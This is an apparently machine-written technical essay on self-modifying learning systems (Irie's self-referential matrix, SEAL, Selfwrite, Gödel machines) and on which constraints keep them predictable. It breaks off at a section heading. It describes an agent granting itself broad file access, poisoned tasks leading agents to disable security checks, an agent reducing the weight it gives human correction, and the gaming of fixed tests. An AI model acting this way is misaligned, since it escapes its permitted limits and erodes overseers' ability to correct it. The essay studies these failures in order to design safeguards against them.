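# Architectural invariants for predicting systems that update their own learning rule

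## Systems that change their own learning rule

A machine learning system gets better at a task by changing stored numbers, which in a neural network are called weights. The weights set how strongly each unit acts on the next, and together they determine the network's output for any input. A learning rule is the procedure that turns experience into changes to the weights. In most systems, people write this rule in advance and it stays the same throughout training. A self-modifying learner is a system whose own learning or actions can also change its learning rule.

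The idea of a system that changes its own learning rule is about as old as the computer. *Agentic-TTT* (2026) traces it to John von Neumann's stored-program design of 1945, which let a program rewrite its own instructions, and to Alan Turing's later remark that this would give a machine a way to learn from experience. For neural networks, the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1987, in which an evolutionary process searched over learning procedures as well as solutions. The idea is attractive because a system in use keeps meeting problems that its makers did not foresee, and a rule that suited the old problems may suit the new ones badly.

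A system that changes its own learning rule is harder to predict. Someone who has read the learning rule of an ordinary system knows how it will respond to experience a year from now, but for a self-modifying system they know only how it will respond at first. To predict it further ahead, they have to find a property that survives all of its changes, and then work out how much that property helps with prediction.

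### An ordinary learner

Write $W$ for the weights, $x_t$ for the example at step $t$, and $L$ for the loss, a number that is large when the network does badly. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight grows. Gradient descent moves every weight a little the other way:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,\nabla L(W_t; x_t)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ scales each gradient step. If every weight counts as a coordinate, a network with twelve weights is a point in a twelve-dimensional weight space, and training traces a path through that space. Distance there is usually measured with the Euclidean norm, written $\|\cdot\|$, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each weight. For weights arranged in a matrix, this is called the Frobenius norm. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) points out that the gradient step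 also exactly minimises a linear approximation of the loss plus $\frac{1}{2\eta}\|W - W_t\|^2$. So even plain gradient descent penalises distance from the current weights $W_t$, and the penalty is heavier when $\eta$ is smaller.

The loss $L$, the learning rate $\eta$ and the update formula are fixed, so an observer can predict two things without seeing any training examples. Every update will point downhill on $L$ for the current example, and its length will be $\eta$ times the length of the gradient.

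Now suppose the network itself supplies the learning rate, so that $\eta_t$ depends on $W_t$ and $x_t$. Each weight update then also changes the size of the next one. The network might also supply the direction of the update or the target it learns towards. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) draws a boundary here between a regime where a system changes its parameters under a fixed optimiser and loss, and one where the update mechanism itself becomes a target of change.

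### One matrix that rewrites itself

The cleanest example of a learner across that boundary is the self-referential weight matrix. It dates from 1993, when Schmidhuber, in *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, described a network that could read and change every one of its own weights. Each connection gets a binary address. A group of output units, the modifying units, spells out an address $mod(t)$, and one further output $\Delta(t)$ gives the amount by which to change the weight found there:

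$$w_{ij}(t+1) = w_{ij}(t) + \Delta(t)\; g\!\left(\|adr(w_{ij}) - mod(t)\|^2\right)$$

The function $g$ is close to one when the address matches and close to zero otherwise, so the network changes one weight at a time. A network with 1,000 connections needs ten modifying units, because ten binary digits are enough to number every connection. The weights that control the modifying units also have addresses, so the network can change how it changes itself. Special input units feed the network's errors back to it.

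Schmidhuber kept an ordinary learner outside this loop. After each training sequence, it uses gradient descent with a constant learning rate to adjust the *initial* weights and reduce the summed error. He presented the design as a thought experiment, reported no trials of it, and warned that it required a lot of computation and that its error surface had unusually many local minima.

Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022) made the idea run at a useful scale in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*. They started from DeltaNet, in which one set of weights, fixed after training, continually programs a second set, and merged the two into a single matrix. At each step, the matrix $W_{t-1}$ receives an input $x_t$ and produces the answer $y_t$, a key $k_t$, a query $q_t$ and a learning rate $\beta_t$.

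$$y_t,\; k_t,\; q_t,\; \beta_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(x_t)$$
$$\bar v_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(k_t), \qquad v_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(q_t)$$
$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \sigma(\beta_t)\,(v_t - \bar v_t)\otimes\phi(k_t)$$

Here $\phi$ is the softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to one, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between zero and one. The outer product $\otimes$ builds a matrix from two vectors by multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other. The matrix currently returns $\bar v_t$ for the key and $v_t$ for the query. The last line changes the matrix so that its response to the key moves part of the way towards $v_t$, a correction known as the delta rule.

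In a small example of a matrix that changes its own learning rule, there are two inputs and one output. The matrix has two columns and six rows: one row for the answer, two for the key, two for the query and one for the learning rate. It starts at the values on the left.

$$W_0=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\2.2&0\\0&0\\0&0\\0&2.2\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\longrightarrow\qquad W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1.625&-0.125\\1.788&-0.138\\0&0\\0&0\\0.413&2.338\\0.625&-1.125\end{pmatrix}$$

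An input with two equal entries gives $\phi(x)=(0.5,\,0.5)$. Multiplying this by $W_0$ gives an answer of 1, a key of $(1.1,\,0)$, a query of $(0,\,1.1)$ and $\beta=0$, so the learning rate $\sigma(\beta)$ is 0.5. The softmax turns the key into roughly $(0.75,\,0.25)$ and the query into roughly $(0.25,\,0.75)$. Multiplying $W_0$ by the softmaxed key gives $\bar v=(1.5,\,1.65,\,0,\,0,\,0.55,\,0.5)$, and multiplying it by the softmaxed query gives $v=(0.5,\,0.55,\,0,\,0,\,1.65,\,-0.5)$. The change from $W_0$ to $W_1$ is the outer product of $0.5(v-\bar v)$ and the softmaxed key.

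When the same input is fed in again, the output is 0.75 instead of 1. The learning rate has dropped from 0.50 to about 0.44 and the key has shifted to about $(0.70,\,0.30)$, so the same input now produces a different update. The update step uses no loss or target. To have the matrix learn from labelled images, Irie and colleagues supply the labels as part of the input, and the current weights determine how the matrix uses them.

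The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows it has. The change in this example has rank one because every row is a multiple of $(0.75,\,0.25)$. A low-rank change has a simple structure, but it need not be small or local. This one changes every nonzero row of $W_0$, and its norm is 0.83, about a fifth of the norm of $W_0$.

In this layer, gradient descent trains only the starting matrix $W_0$. After that, the matrix generates its own updates, while the equations and the functions $\phi$ and $\sigma$ stay as designed. The full version has four learning rates, one for each group of rows.

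The self-referential matrix's gains over DeltaNet are modest and don't appear on every test. On a standard test of learning to classify photographs from five examples per class, Irie and colleagues report 61.4% for the self-referential matrix and 62.7% for DeltaNet. When the task switched midway from handwritten characters to photographs, the self-referential matrix scored 53.3% on the photographs and DeltaNet scored 50.4%. They also trained agents on six video games at once. On unseen levels, the self-modifying agent had a normalised score of 20.0, compared with 15.3 for the same network without self-modification. When they reset the accumulated weight changes at short fixed intervals, the score fell to 16.1, so most of the benefit came from letting the changes accumulate over whole episodes.

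### SEAL and Hope

Large language models can also change how they learn by writing their own training data. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, in which a model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", a set of statements derived from the passage, and a standard finetuning procedure then trains the model on those statements. In a second version, for abstract puzzles, the self-edit selects data transformations and settings such as the learning rate from a fixed list of tools. An outer loop tests the updated model and trains it to produce more of the self-edits that helped. The model therefore learns how to turn new material into training data and settings, while the finetuning procedure, the tools, the test questions and the outer loop stay fixed. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle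 be arbitrary code, but that SEAL confines it to data and settings which a fixed operator applies; a model that wrote new weight values directly would have no such intermediary. When the model answered questions without the passage in view, accuracy was 33.5% after training on the raw passage, 39.7% with self-edits from the untrained model and 47.0% after two rounds of the outer loop. On eight puzzles, chosen because a hand-tuned configuration could solve them all, success rose from 20% to 72.5%. Self-edits change the same weights that the model uses to write them, and accuracy on earlier passages declined as edits accumulated. Zweiger and colleagues also raise the possibility of letting the model draft its own test questions, which would give it control over a part of the system that SEAL keeps fixed.

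Hope, the architecture that Behrouz and colleagues propose as part of Nested Learning, builds the change of rule into its layers. They treat a model as a set of nested learning problems and rank its components by how often they update. In an ordinary Transformer, the network design behind most language models, attention responds to every word, while the other layers stop changing when training ends. Hope fills the gap between these two extremes with a chain of blocks that update at several speeds, so that a slow block may still hold what a fast one has overwritten. Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*, say the purpose is to reduce such forgetting. A self-modifying part comes before the chain and is made of small memories. One holds the content, and the others produce the key, the value to store, the learning rate and the fraction of old content to retain. Each memory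 generates its own training target and updates as the model processes the text. Ordinary training sets the memories' initial states, as with Irie's matrix, and the projection that forms queries, which does not adapt afterwards. The update schedule, the squared-error objective inside each memory and the form of the update step stay fixed. For some of the continual-learning tests, Behrouz and colleagues started with two existing Llama 3 models and put their feedforward blocks on different update schedules. Those results seem to bear more on the use of several speeds than on self-modification.

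### Why the starting rule does not predict the later system

Each of these designs has outer equations that never change, and these can fairly be called its "real" learning rule. They permit exact prediction in one sense, because anyone given $W_0$ and the complete list of future inputs can run Irie's equations forward to get the result. But this simulates the system and requires the inputs in advance. When a system acts in the world, its inputs depend partly on its own earlier outputs.

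Without the inputs, the shell gives little basis for prediction, because the same $W_0$ becomes a different learner for each stream of experience. cybertronai's *self-referential-weight-matrix*, a toy version of the 1993 idea, shows this. A network with 169 trained parameters is given four worked examples of a logical function (AND, OR, XOR or NAND), writes into a small matrix of its own weights, and then answers four queries. It gets 99.6% of them right in the main run, and the matrix it has written looks different for each function. The self-modification is limited, since the parts that control the writing stay fixed and the written matrix returns to zero after every eight steps. cybertronai expects a version with one continuously changing matrix to be much harder to train, but has not tried it.

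Feedback makes matters worse. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionHOPE*, carried Hope's self-modifying part over to image recognition and found that, applied directly, it made training unstable. Their analysis uses memories that are plain matrices. Each memory $M$ then changes by multiplication:

$$M_t = M_{t-1}\,T_t, \qquad T_t = \alpha_t I - \eta_t k_t k_t^{\top} - \eta_t (k_t - v_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

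$I$ is the identity matrix, and the memories themselves produce the retention $\alpha_t$, the learning rate $\eta_t$, the key $k_t$ and the value $v_t$. The formula allows $T_t$ to stretch what it multiplies. A stretch of 5% per step, always in the same direction, grows to a factor of about 130 after a hundred steps, and the enlarged memories then set the next learning rate. A small error in an observer's estimate of the starting weights can grow in the same way.

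Outer training selects a $W_0$ whose self-modifications reduced the error on the training sequences. During later operation, the update either doesn't use the error or receives it only as another input. Irie and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees that the self-modifications will preserve the training objective over the long run. An ordinary learner can also generalise badly, but its update formula still targets the same loss.

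Designers are giving systems more control over their own learning rules. *Greedy dynamical meta-learning* (2026) argues that gradient descent becomes unstable over long time horizons and proposes an agent that learns to modify its own weights. *Agentic-TTT* trains a policy that decides when and how a deployed model should update itself.

### Invariants

Programmers face a milder form of the same problem when they write a loop, because it may run a million times and nobody can check each pass. They use a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass. For example, a loop that starts with 48 and 18 and repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger gives 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 6. The numbers change, but their greatest common divisor is always 6. Anyone who has checked that a single subtraction preserves the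 divisor knows, without running the loop, that it will end with both numbers equal to that divisor.

An invariant of a learner is, likewise, a property that stays true after every change the system can make. This is harder to establish than a loop invariant because a programmer checks one fixed loop body, while a self-modifying learner changes its own update rule as it runs. The property has to survive every update the learner could come to produce, including those nobody has seen yet.

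Peng and colleagues, for example, limit the learning rate at every step so that the first two terms of $T_t$ together stretch no vector by more than a factor of $\alpha_t$, and the last term stretches none by more than $1-\alpha_t$. By the triangle inequality, the spectral norm of $T_t$ (the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector) is then at most one. No memory can therefore grow beyond its initial norm during a scan of an image, whatever the image contains and whatever learning rates the memories generate.

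The value of an invariant of this kind depends on whether it can be enforced on every update, what it implies about behaviour, and what change it leaves open. The bound in VisionHOPE can be enforced on every update because it is part of the computation and the memories cannot rewrite it. It implies that the output, which is a memory multiplied by a query, cannot grow without limit during the scan. It leaves open nearly everything about what the output means, since a memory $M$ and its negative $-M$ have the same norm but give opposite answers. Some invariants are useless even though they hold after every update, such as the fact that Irie's matrix in the small example always has twelve entries.

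The question about behaviour needs a measure of its own, because distance in weight space compares numbers inside the network and says nothing directly about outputs. A language model's output is a list of probabilities for the next piece of text. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how much one such list $P$ differs from another list $Q$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

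The KL divergence from $P$ to $Q$ is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as $Q$ gives low probability to things that $P$ makes likely. If an earlier model gives two answers equal odds and a later one gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence from the earlier to the later is 0.51 with natural logarithms. The order matters, because the divergence from the later to the earlier is 0.37. A measured KL divergence also applies only to the inputs tested, so two models that agree perfectly on a thousand test prompts may disagree on the next.

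Four candidate invariants recur in proposals for keeping a changing learner predictable. A frozen objective keeps the component that scores the learner's behaviour, such as a reward model or a fixed grader, where the learner cannot write to it. An update cap limits the size, rank or number of weight changes in one step or over a whole run. A designer can also store an earlier set of weights, called anchor weights, and pull later weights back towards them. Finally, a monitor can track how far the weights have moved from their starting point and raise an alarm or stop the run when the distance passes a threshold.

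## Listing what the learner can write to and who enforces each limit

None of these candidate invariants holds on its own. Freezing the reward model does not help if the learner can edit the settings file that determines which reward model is loaded, and an update cap fails if the learner can change it. Choosing an invariant, or judging a claim that one holds, therefore requires a list of every component that affects the system's future behaviour. The list should record whether the learner can write to each component and what would prevent it from doing so. The learner's write perimeter contains everything it can alter, directly or through its actions.

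### The components

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, describe a self-modifying agent as having five parts: what it can represent, its update rule, the layer that accepts or rejects its self-edits, its memory and its reward. They argue that current safety work focuses mostly on the reward and the memory. An agent that controls its own representations, update rule and acceptance layer could keep behaving well in tests while later correction affected it less and less.

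In practice it helps to list the weights, the learning rule's parameters, the optimiser's state and working memory separately, because different programs and people control them. Parameters such as the learning rate sit in a settings file in most systems, but in Irie's matrix they are rows of the weight matrix itself. Many optimisers keep a state, usually running averages of past gradients, so two networks with identical weights can take different next steps. Working memory is whatever else the system carries forward, such as the text a language model is reading or the notes it has saved to disk.

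The objective module scores behaviour, and an acceptance gate tests a proposed self-modification before it takes effect. Training data belongs on the list because it affects every update. So does the surrounding code, often called the harness, which loads the weights, runs the tools, applies the updates and checks permissions.

The learner may reach some of these components only indirectly, as when its outputs shape the data it later learns from. Other people may produce the rest of that data. According to the survey *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a few poisoned training tasks can lead a self-modifying agent to write permanent rules into its harness that switch off security checks on later, harmless tasks. An outsider with access only to the data can therefore change the code through the agent.

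Settings files are also easy to overlook. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026) describes an agent that, when asked to create a file, granted itself write access to the user's whole home directory and then wrote there. The remedy is a program that blocks changes to certain settings when the agent tries to save them. These settings include the directories that the file tools may write to, the people who may send the agent messages, and the commands it may not run. The protection depends on the list being complete, because the agent can change every other setting. For example, it can enable a new tool, which might write files without checking the directory limit.

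### Hard and soft constraints

The refusal in that example is a hard constraint, because the program that rejects the change is one the agent cannot write to. An instruction telling the agent not to make the change would be a soft constraint, since the agent itself would decide whether to comply. In training, soft constraints are usually penalties added to the loss.

A single weight $w$ is enough to show the difference. Suppose the task loss is lowest at $w=3$, but the designer wants $w$ to stay at or below 1 and adds a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on values above 1:

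$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w-3)^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(w-1)^2$$

Gradient descent settles at $w=(3+\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. That is 2 when $\lambda=1$, 1.2 when $\lambda=9$ and 1.02 when $\lambda=99$. No finite penalty brings the weight down to 1. If the task loss later becomes ten times as large, a weight that had settled at 1.2 rises to about 2.05. A hard constraint would be a separate program that resets any value above 1 to 1 after every step. The weight would then stay within the limit however the task loss changed.

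Even this comparison overstates how well the penalty works, because it assumes that the learner keeps descending a loss that includes the penalty. A learner that can set $\lambda$ to zero goes straight to 3. In a learner that generates its own updates, such as Irie's matrix, a penalty could influence the starting weights but would have no direct effect on later updates.

Wang and colleagues give an example in which task reward and human correction both influence an agent at first. The agent then edits its update rule so that the weight on correction shrinks towards zero while the weight on task reward stays high. The training loop still runs and the agent still improves at its task, but the same amount of correction changes it less and less.

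Their experiment gives this only weak support. They trained a small classifier either up to a fixed budget of total step size or well beyond it, then gave each version the same corrective training. The improvement on held-out correction data was 0.0050 for the version within the budget and 0.0044 for the version that trained longest. The reported spread was over 0.003 for each figure, so the difference could easily be noise. The classifier also never edited its own update rule.

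*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* recommends keeping grading scripts, tests and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox (the restricted environment where its code runs). The operating system then blocks any direct attempt to alter them. Other safeguards, such as tracking where a stored memory came from or retesting old versions of an agent, mainly reveal problems that already exist. They become part of a hard constraint only if something outside the learner reliably acts on the results.

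The enforcer also needs evidence the learner cannot fabricate. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) proposes a design in which a modified version of an agent may report on its own quality, but its report cannot put it into service. Independent checkers must vouch for it, and the system judges their independence by who controls them, so an agent cannot approve itself by starting several checkers under different names.

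### Selfwrite

*Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) reports a system, Selfwrite, in which Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with 27 billion weights, edits its own weights directly. The model writes a program that constructs the weight change, whereas SEAL leaves the change to a finetuning procedure. No step in Selfwrite computes a gradient.

The experiment ran for five generations on mathematics problems. At the start of each generation, the current model answered 500 freshly drawn problems four times each. It then worked in eight separate sessions of up to 30 rounds of tool use each. It could read its own answers and reasoning, inspect its weights, and measure its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Each session produced one program, which built one candidate edit.

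The instructions to the model suggest one way of making an edit. The program averages a layer's activations over problems the model got wrong and over problems it got right, subtracts one average from the other, and scales the difference to length one. The result is a direction $d$ that separates failure from success in that layer. The program then removes part of that direction from a matrix that produces the layer's output:

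$$W' = W - \alpha\, d\,d^{\top} W$$

This rank-one change removes all of the matrix's output along $d$ when $\alpha=1$ and half of it when $\alpha=0.5$.

A fixed check rejects any candidate whose change to any weight matrix has a rank above 64 or a norm above 10% of that matrix's current norm. Each candidate that passes then answers 500 hidden gate problems, four times each. The loop compares its score on each problem with the current model's score and merges the candidate with the largest average gain, if that gain is above zero. The merged model writes the next generation's edits. The model never sees the gate problems, but later sessions receive each earlier candidate's results and the ID numbers of the problems it fixed or broke.

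Accuracy on the gate problems rose from 73.95% to 75.15%, 75.65%, 75.75% and 76.45% over the first four generations. In the fifth, no candidate improved on the current model, so the weights did not change. On 500 test problems not used in the loop, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%. The share of test problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts rose from 82.60% to 84.80%.

The gate figures exaggerate the improvement because the loop selected edits that did well on those same problems. The test gain of 1.45 points is 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. An accuracy measured on 500 problems has a standard error of up to about 1.9 points. Comparing the two models on the same problems reduces the uncertainty, but Zhang and Li give no error range for the test gain. They also report no comparison with random edits of the same size selected by the same gate. Their results are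 reasonable evidence that a model can edit its own weights for a few generations without damaging its mathematical performance, but much weaker evidence that its edits are better than random ones.

For the purpose of prediction, the more useful part of Selfwrite is how its designers divided up control.

| Component | Can the model write to it? | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, through a program that builds an edit | The check on rank and norm, then the gate |
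| Learning-rule parameters | In part: the edited model writes the next edit | A fixed loop sets the tools, the caps and the merging formula |
| Optimiser state | There is none, because no gradient step runs | Nothing needed |
| Working memory | Yes: session variables, saved edits and an archive of past programs | Limits on time and storage, but none on what the programs contain |
| Objective module | No | A fixed program matches answers, and no tool lets the model run it on a candidate |
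| Acceptance gate | No, though the model sees past scores | No tool accepts the number of a gate problem |
| Training data | Not the problems, but it studies its own answers to them | The loop draws problems from a fixed pool |
| Surrounding code | No | The model's programs run in a separate process without a network connection and reach the system only through fixed tools |

The main limits are hard by design, since the model cannot write to the caps, the gate or the loop. Several of them depend on the last row, because a program that escaped its sandbox might also be able to alter the gate or the caps. Zhang and Li describe how the sandbox works but report no attempt to break out of it, so the "no" entries describe the design and have not been tested.

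The learning-rule row shows why Selfwrite is a self-modifying learner. The loop stays the same, but earlier edits change the network that chooses later ones. The gate does not check how the network chooses. It scores only mathematics, so only the caps protect anything else that earlier training put into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and the caps apply to each edit separately.

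*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a self-improving research agent with different limits. A protected core, the kernel, does the grading. It rejects any edit that changes one of its own files by even a single byte, and it holds for review any self-modification with a suspiciously large gain. The agent may propose new evaluators, but in normal use they have no effect until a human approves them. In autonomous mode, the kernel approves them after testing them on known cases, trying to exploit them and independently rechecking the final result. A list that names a human as the enforcer for new evaluators would therefore be wrong for autonomous mode.

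*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) makes the search for better evaluators part of the loop. Each new evaluator has to pass a test against known correct answers, which no evaluator controls. That test is the hard constraint, so an observer who wants to know what the system will come to reward should examine it. The list also goes out of date when the evaluator can be replaced. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a constraint verified for one evaluator may fail once the system has revised that evaluator.

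### Can a program protect part of itself?

All of these designs rely on something outside the learner to enforce its limits. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that writing a limit into the learner's own program, with an instruction never to remove it, cannot give a hard guarantee if the program can rewrite all of its source code.

Zhang and colleagues consider a program that reads its own source, simulates it for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified source, which runs next. The source contains the evaluator, the modifier (the part that writes the changes) and a kernel that keeps the loop going. A trajectory is a sequence of these self-modifications. They call it viable if every program before the last one still works as a self-improving program of this kind.

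The central theorem is that a viable trajectory leads from such a program to any source code. The proof uses a modifier that writes strings into a spare region of the program, in order of length, until the region contains the desired text. One further step outputs that text as the new program. Replacing the kernel takes more care because the kernel does the rewriting. The program installs a new kernel as inactive data, redirects execution to it, and then overwrites the old one.

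Zhang and colleagues' Corollary A1, the result that bears on invariants, follows from this theorem. For any region of the source that holds a safety rule, some viable trajectory rewrites that region. Adding an evaluator that vetoes such edits does not help, because its code is part of the same source and some trajectory rewrites that too. They conclude that only a boundary outside the program, such as a separate runtime, hardware or an institution, can preserve the rule unconditionally.

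It is less clear what this implies for an actual system, because the theorem establishes that a path exists but gives no reason to think it likely. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change, and Zhang and colleagues remark that a real evaluator would restrict which paths a system takes but not which paths are possible. The enumeration is also impractical, since starting from an empty region it would need at least $2^{1000}-1$ steps to reach a particular text of 1,000 bits.

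The corollary also does not apply directly to any given program. Zhang and colleagues define each step as running the evaluator and modifier stored in the program at that moment. Both are deterministic, and a step in their model takes no outside input, so each starting program has exactly one trajectory. A program whose modifier always returns the source unchanged never rewrites anything. The proof reaches every possible source only by replacing the program's own modifier and evaluator with an enumerating modifier and a permissive evaluator. The corollary is therefore better read as a claim about the architecture, in which no region is safe under every choice of modifier.

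On that reading, an internal invariant can still hold for a particular program. If the modifier never changes the safety rule, the kernel, the evaluator or itself, then the rule stays intact at each step and therefore at all of them. The same reasoning shows that a loop preserves the greatest common divisor. Someone has to check that the modifier behaves this way, which may be possible for a short modifier written by hand. It is far beyond current methods for a network with 27 billion weights, and the check would also have to cover every input that might influence the network.

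No general procedure can replace this work. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) shows that when a system has unrestricted power to modify itself, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a property known to hold now will still hold after the next modification. The paper adds that such systems may remain safe, and its result does not rule out proofs about individual systems.

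The corollary also assumes full write access, which the model in Selfwrite does not have. The model cannot rewrite the gate, caps or loop, so the argument does not apply to them. It applies more naturally to limits that exist only in the weights, though the model can change the weights only through capped edits that pass the gate.

Zhang and colleagues describe human and institutional oversight as the natural boundary and, at present, the only one. This claim is stronger than their corollary, which also allows a runtime or hardware to enforce the boundary. Selfwrite's cap check already enforces one without a person. A human enforcer is also not automatically outside the write perimeter. If an operator approves changes based on summaries that the learner writes, the learner can influence the approval through its actions.

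Wang and colleagues similarly conclude that an acceptance gate gives no lasting protection if the agent can freely edit it. They allow a gate inside the editable part only if it must satisfy the same invariant it imposes on other edits. The best-known design with such a gate is more than twenty years old.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite almost any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

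The machine starts with two pieces of software. One deals with the outside world, and the other searches for proofs. The machine also holds a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its initial software, what it may assume about its environment, and how it receives rewards. A final group of axioms defines its utility, which is typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

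$$u(s,Env)=E_\mu\!\left[\sum_{\tau=time}^{T} r(\tau)\;\Big|\;s,Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the machine's complete internal state, $Env$ is the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$ and $T$ is the end of the machine's life. $E_\mu$ is the expected value under a probability distribution $\mu$ over the environment's possible responses.

The proof searcher looks for a rewriting program, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*, together with a proof that running it beats carrying on as before. A single bit in memory represents the decision. The machine needs to prove the following statement, called the target theorem, for some time $t_1$ that has not yet passed:

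$$u[s(t_1)\oplus(switchbit=1),\,Env(t_1)] \;>\; u[s(t_1)\oplus(switchbit=0),\,Env(t_1)]$$

The left side is the expected utility if the machine sets the bit to 1 and runs *switchprog*. The right side is the expected utility if it leaves the bit at 0 and keeps searching. When the machine finds a valid proof in time, it sets the bit and hands control to *switchprog*, which may then change everything except a few parts that the hardware reserves, such as the clock and the inputs from the environment.

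The right side of the inequality includes every better rewrite the machine might find if it kept searching. A proof of the target theorem shows that switching now is better than waiting, not just better than never changing. The left side counts everything that happens after the switch, including later rewrites. This is Schmidhuber's answer to the worry that a useful first change might lead to a destructive second one. The machine makes the first change only if it can prove that the change pays off when all its consequences are counted. The guarantee holds only if the axioms are consistent, and it applies to the real world only if they also describe the hardware and environment correctly.

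The machine can replace any part of its software. It can even change its utility function if it can prove that the new one is better by the old one's standard. A function that led to different behaviour would usually fail this test because the old function would rate that behaviour lower. A function that led to the same choices but was quicker to compute might pass.

The proof requirement itself can disappear too. In Schmidhuber's example, the environment gives the most reward for repeating one simple action as fast as possible, so the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. The requirement ensures that each rewrite improves expected utility according to the utility function in force just before it. An observer who accepts the axioms can therefore rule out any rewrite that makes things worse by that measure, but still cannot predict what the machine will do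 or how its later software will work.

Schmidhuber also allows a weaker target theorem, with "at least as high" in place of "higher". The machine may then make changes that leave its utility the same, so anything the utility function does not depend on can change over time. Under either version, a safety rule survives only to the extent that breaking it lowers the machine's utility.

The Gödel machine's write access is also limited. It cannot directly rewrite its inputs, which carry its rewards, as Zhang and colleagues note when comparing it with their own construction. The reward signal therefore comes from outside the part of the system that the machine can directly rewrite. The text of the axioms is stored in rewritable memory, where the proof requirement protects it.

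### Why working systems use tests instead of proofs

Nobody has built a general-purpose learner that meets the proof requirement. Schmidhuber's 2006 overview, *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, acknowledged that practical Gödel machines did not yet exist and would probably need a careful choice of axioms and first proof searcher. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) called the requirement impractical and dropped it.

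One obstacle is that the proofs need axioms that cover the hardware, the software and the environment in enough detail to compare two futures. No one knows how to write such axioms for a language model that talks to people and uses the internet. Even in narrower settings the evidence about performance is usually noisy, as *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out, and a noisy measurement is hard to turn into a formal proof of higher utility.

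The search is also slow. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries out programs that generate proofs, and gives a program of $l$ instructions a share of about $K^{-l}$ of its time, where $K$ is the number of possible instructions. The search can take $K^l$ times as long as running the right program. For a program of 20 instructions drawn from a set of 10, the factor is $10^{20}$. Schmidhuber counts the method as optimal in one technical sense, because the factor does not grow with the difficulty of the proof. The machine could later replace the searcher with a faster one, but it would first have to use the slow one to prove that the replacement was worthwhile.

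The machine has to ignore some useful rewrites because it cannot prove that they are useful. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and these can include statements that a rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber considers this tolerable because people could not prove those rewrites useful either. A related problem arises when the new version will also act on proofs. To trust it fully, the old version would have to prove that whatever its own axioms imply is true, which no consistent system can prove about itself. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring only approximate trust over a limited number of steps.

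In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and nothing else. Suppose the current program outputs 0 and an improved program would output 1. Consider a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate accepts this candidate, it has accepted a program that is no better than the current one, and if it rejects the candidate, it has rejected a real improvement. The result also holds for gates that make random choices and are allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

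The Gödel machine avoids the contradiction by giving up completeness, since it ignores any improvement it cannot prove. Most working systems instead limit the question to a finite number of candidates, with a fixed amount of testing for each. A gate can then test every candidate, and Moser and colleagues show that it can find an improvement in the test score whenever one of the candidates provides it. The guarantee covers only the test score, and the quality that the score is meant to measure can fall while the score rises.

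*Darwin Gödel Machine* describes agents that rewrite their own code. It tests each new version on programming tasks and archives the successful ones. A version enters the archive only if it compiles and can still edit code, since otherwise it could not produce further versions. Every new version must pass this check, but passing gives very little information about what else the version will do.

Wu and colleagues try to recover part of the old guarantee with statistics. Their gate accepts an update only when a test provides strong enough evidence of improvement, and it divides a fixed allowance for error among all future tests. Someone who will tolerate a 5% chance of ever accepting a useless update could allow 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second, and keep halving the allowance for each test after that. The total never exceeds 5%, however long the system runs. Later updates need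 stronger evidence, so the gate needs more testing or misses more real improvements. The bound depends on each test remaining valid given everything that came before it.

*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) argues that a better score on validation data is a reliable sign of learning only if the range of models the agent can turn itself into stays limited relative to the amount of data. An agent that keeps enlarging that range can eventually find a version of itself that fits any fixed set of tests.

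Selfwrite sets a lower standard for merging edits than Wu and colleagues do. Its loop computes a 95% confidence interval for each candidate's gain and shows it to later sessions, but the interval doesn't affect the decision to merge. The third edit was merged into the weights because it produced two more correct answers out of 2,000.

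## Freezing the objective

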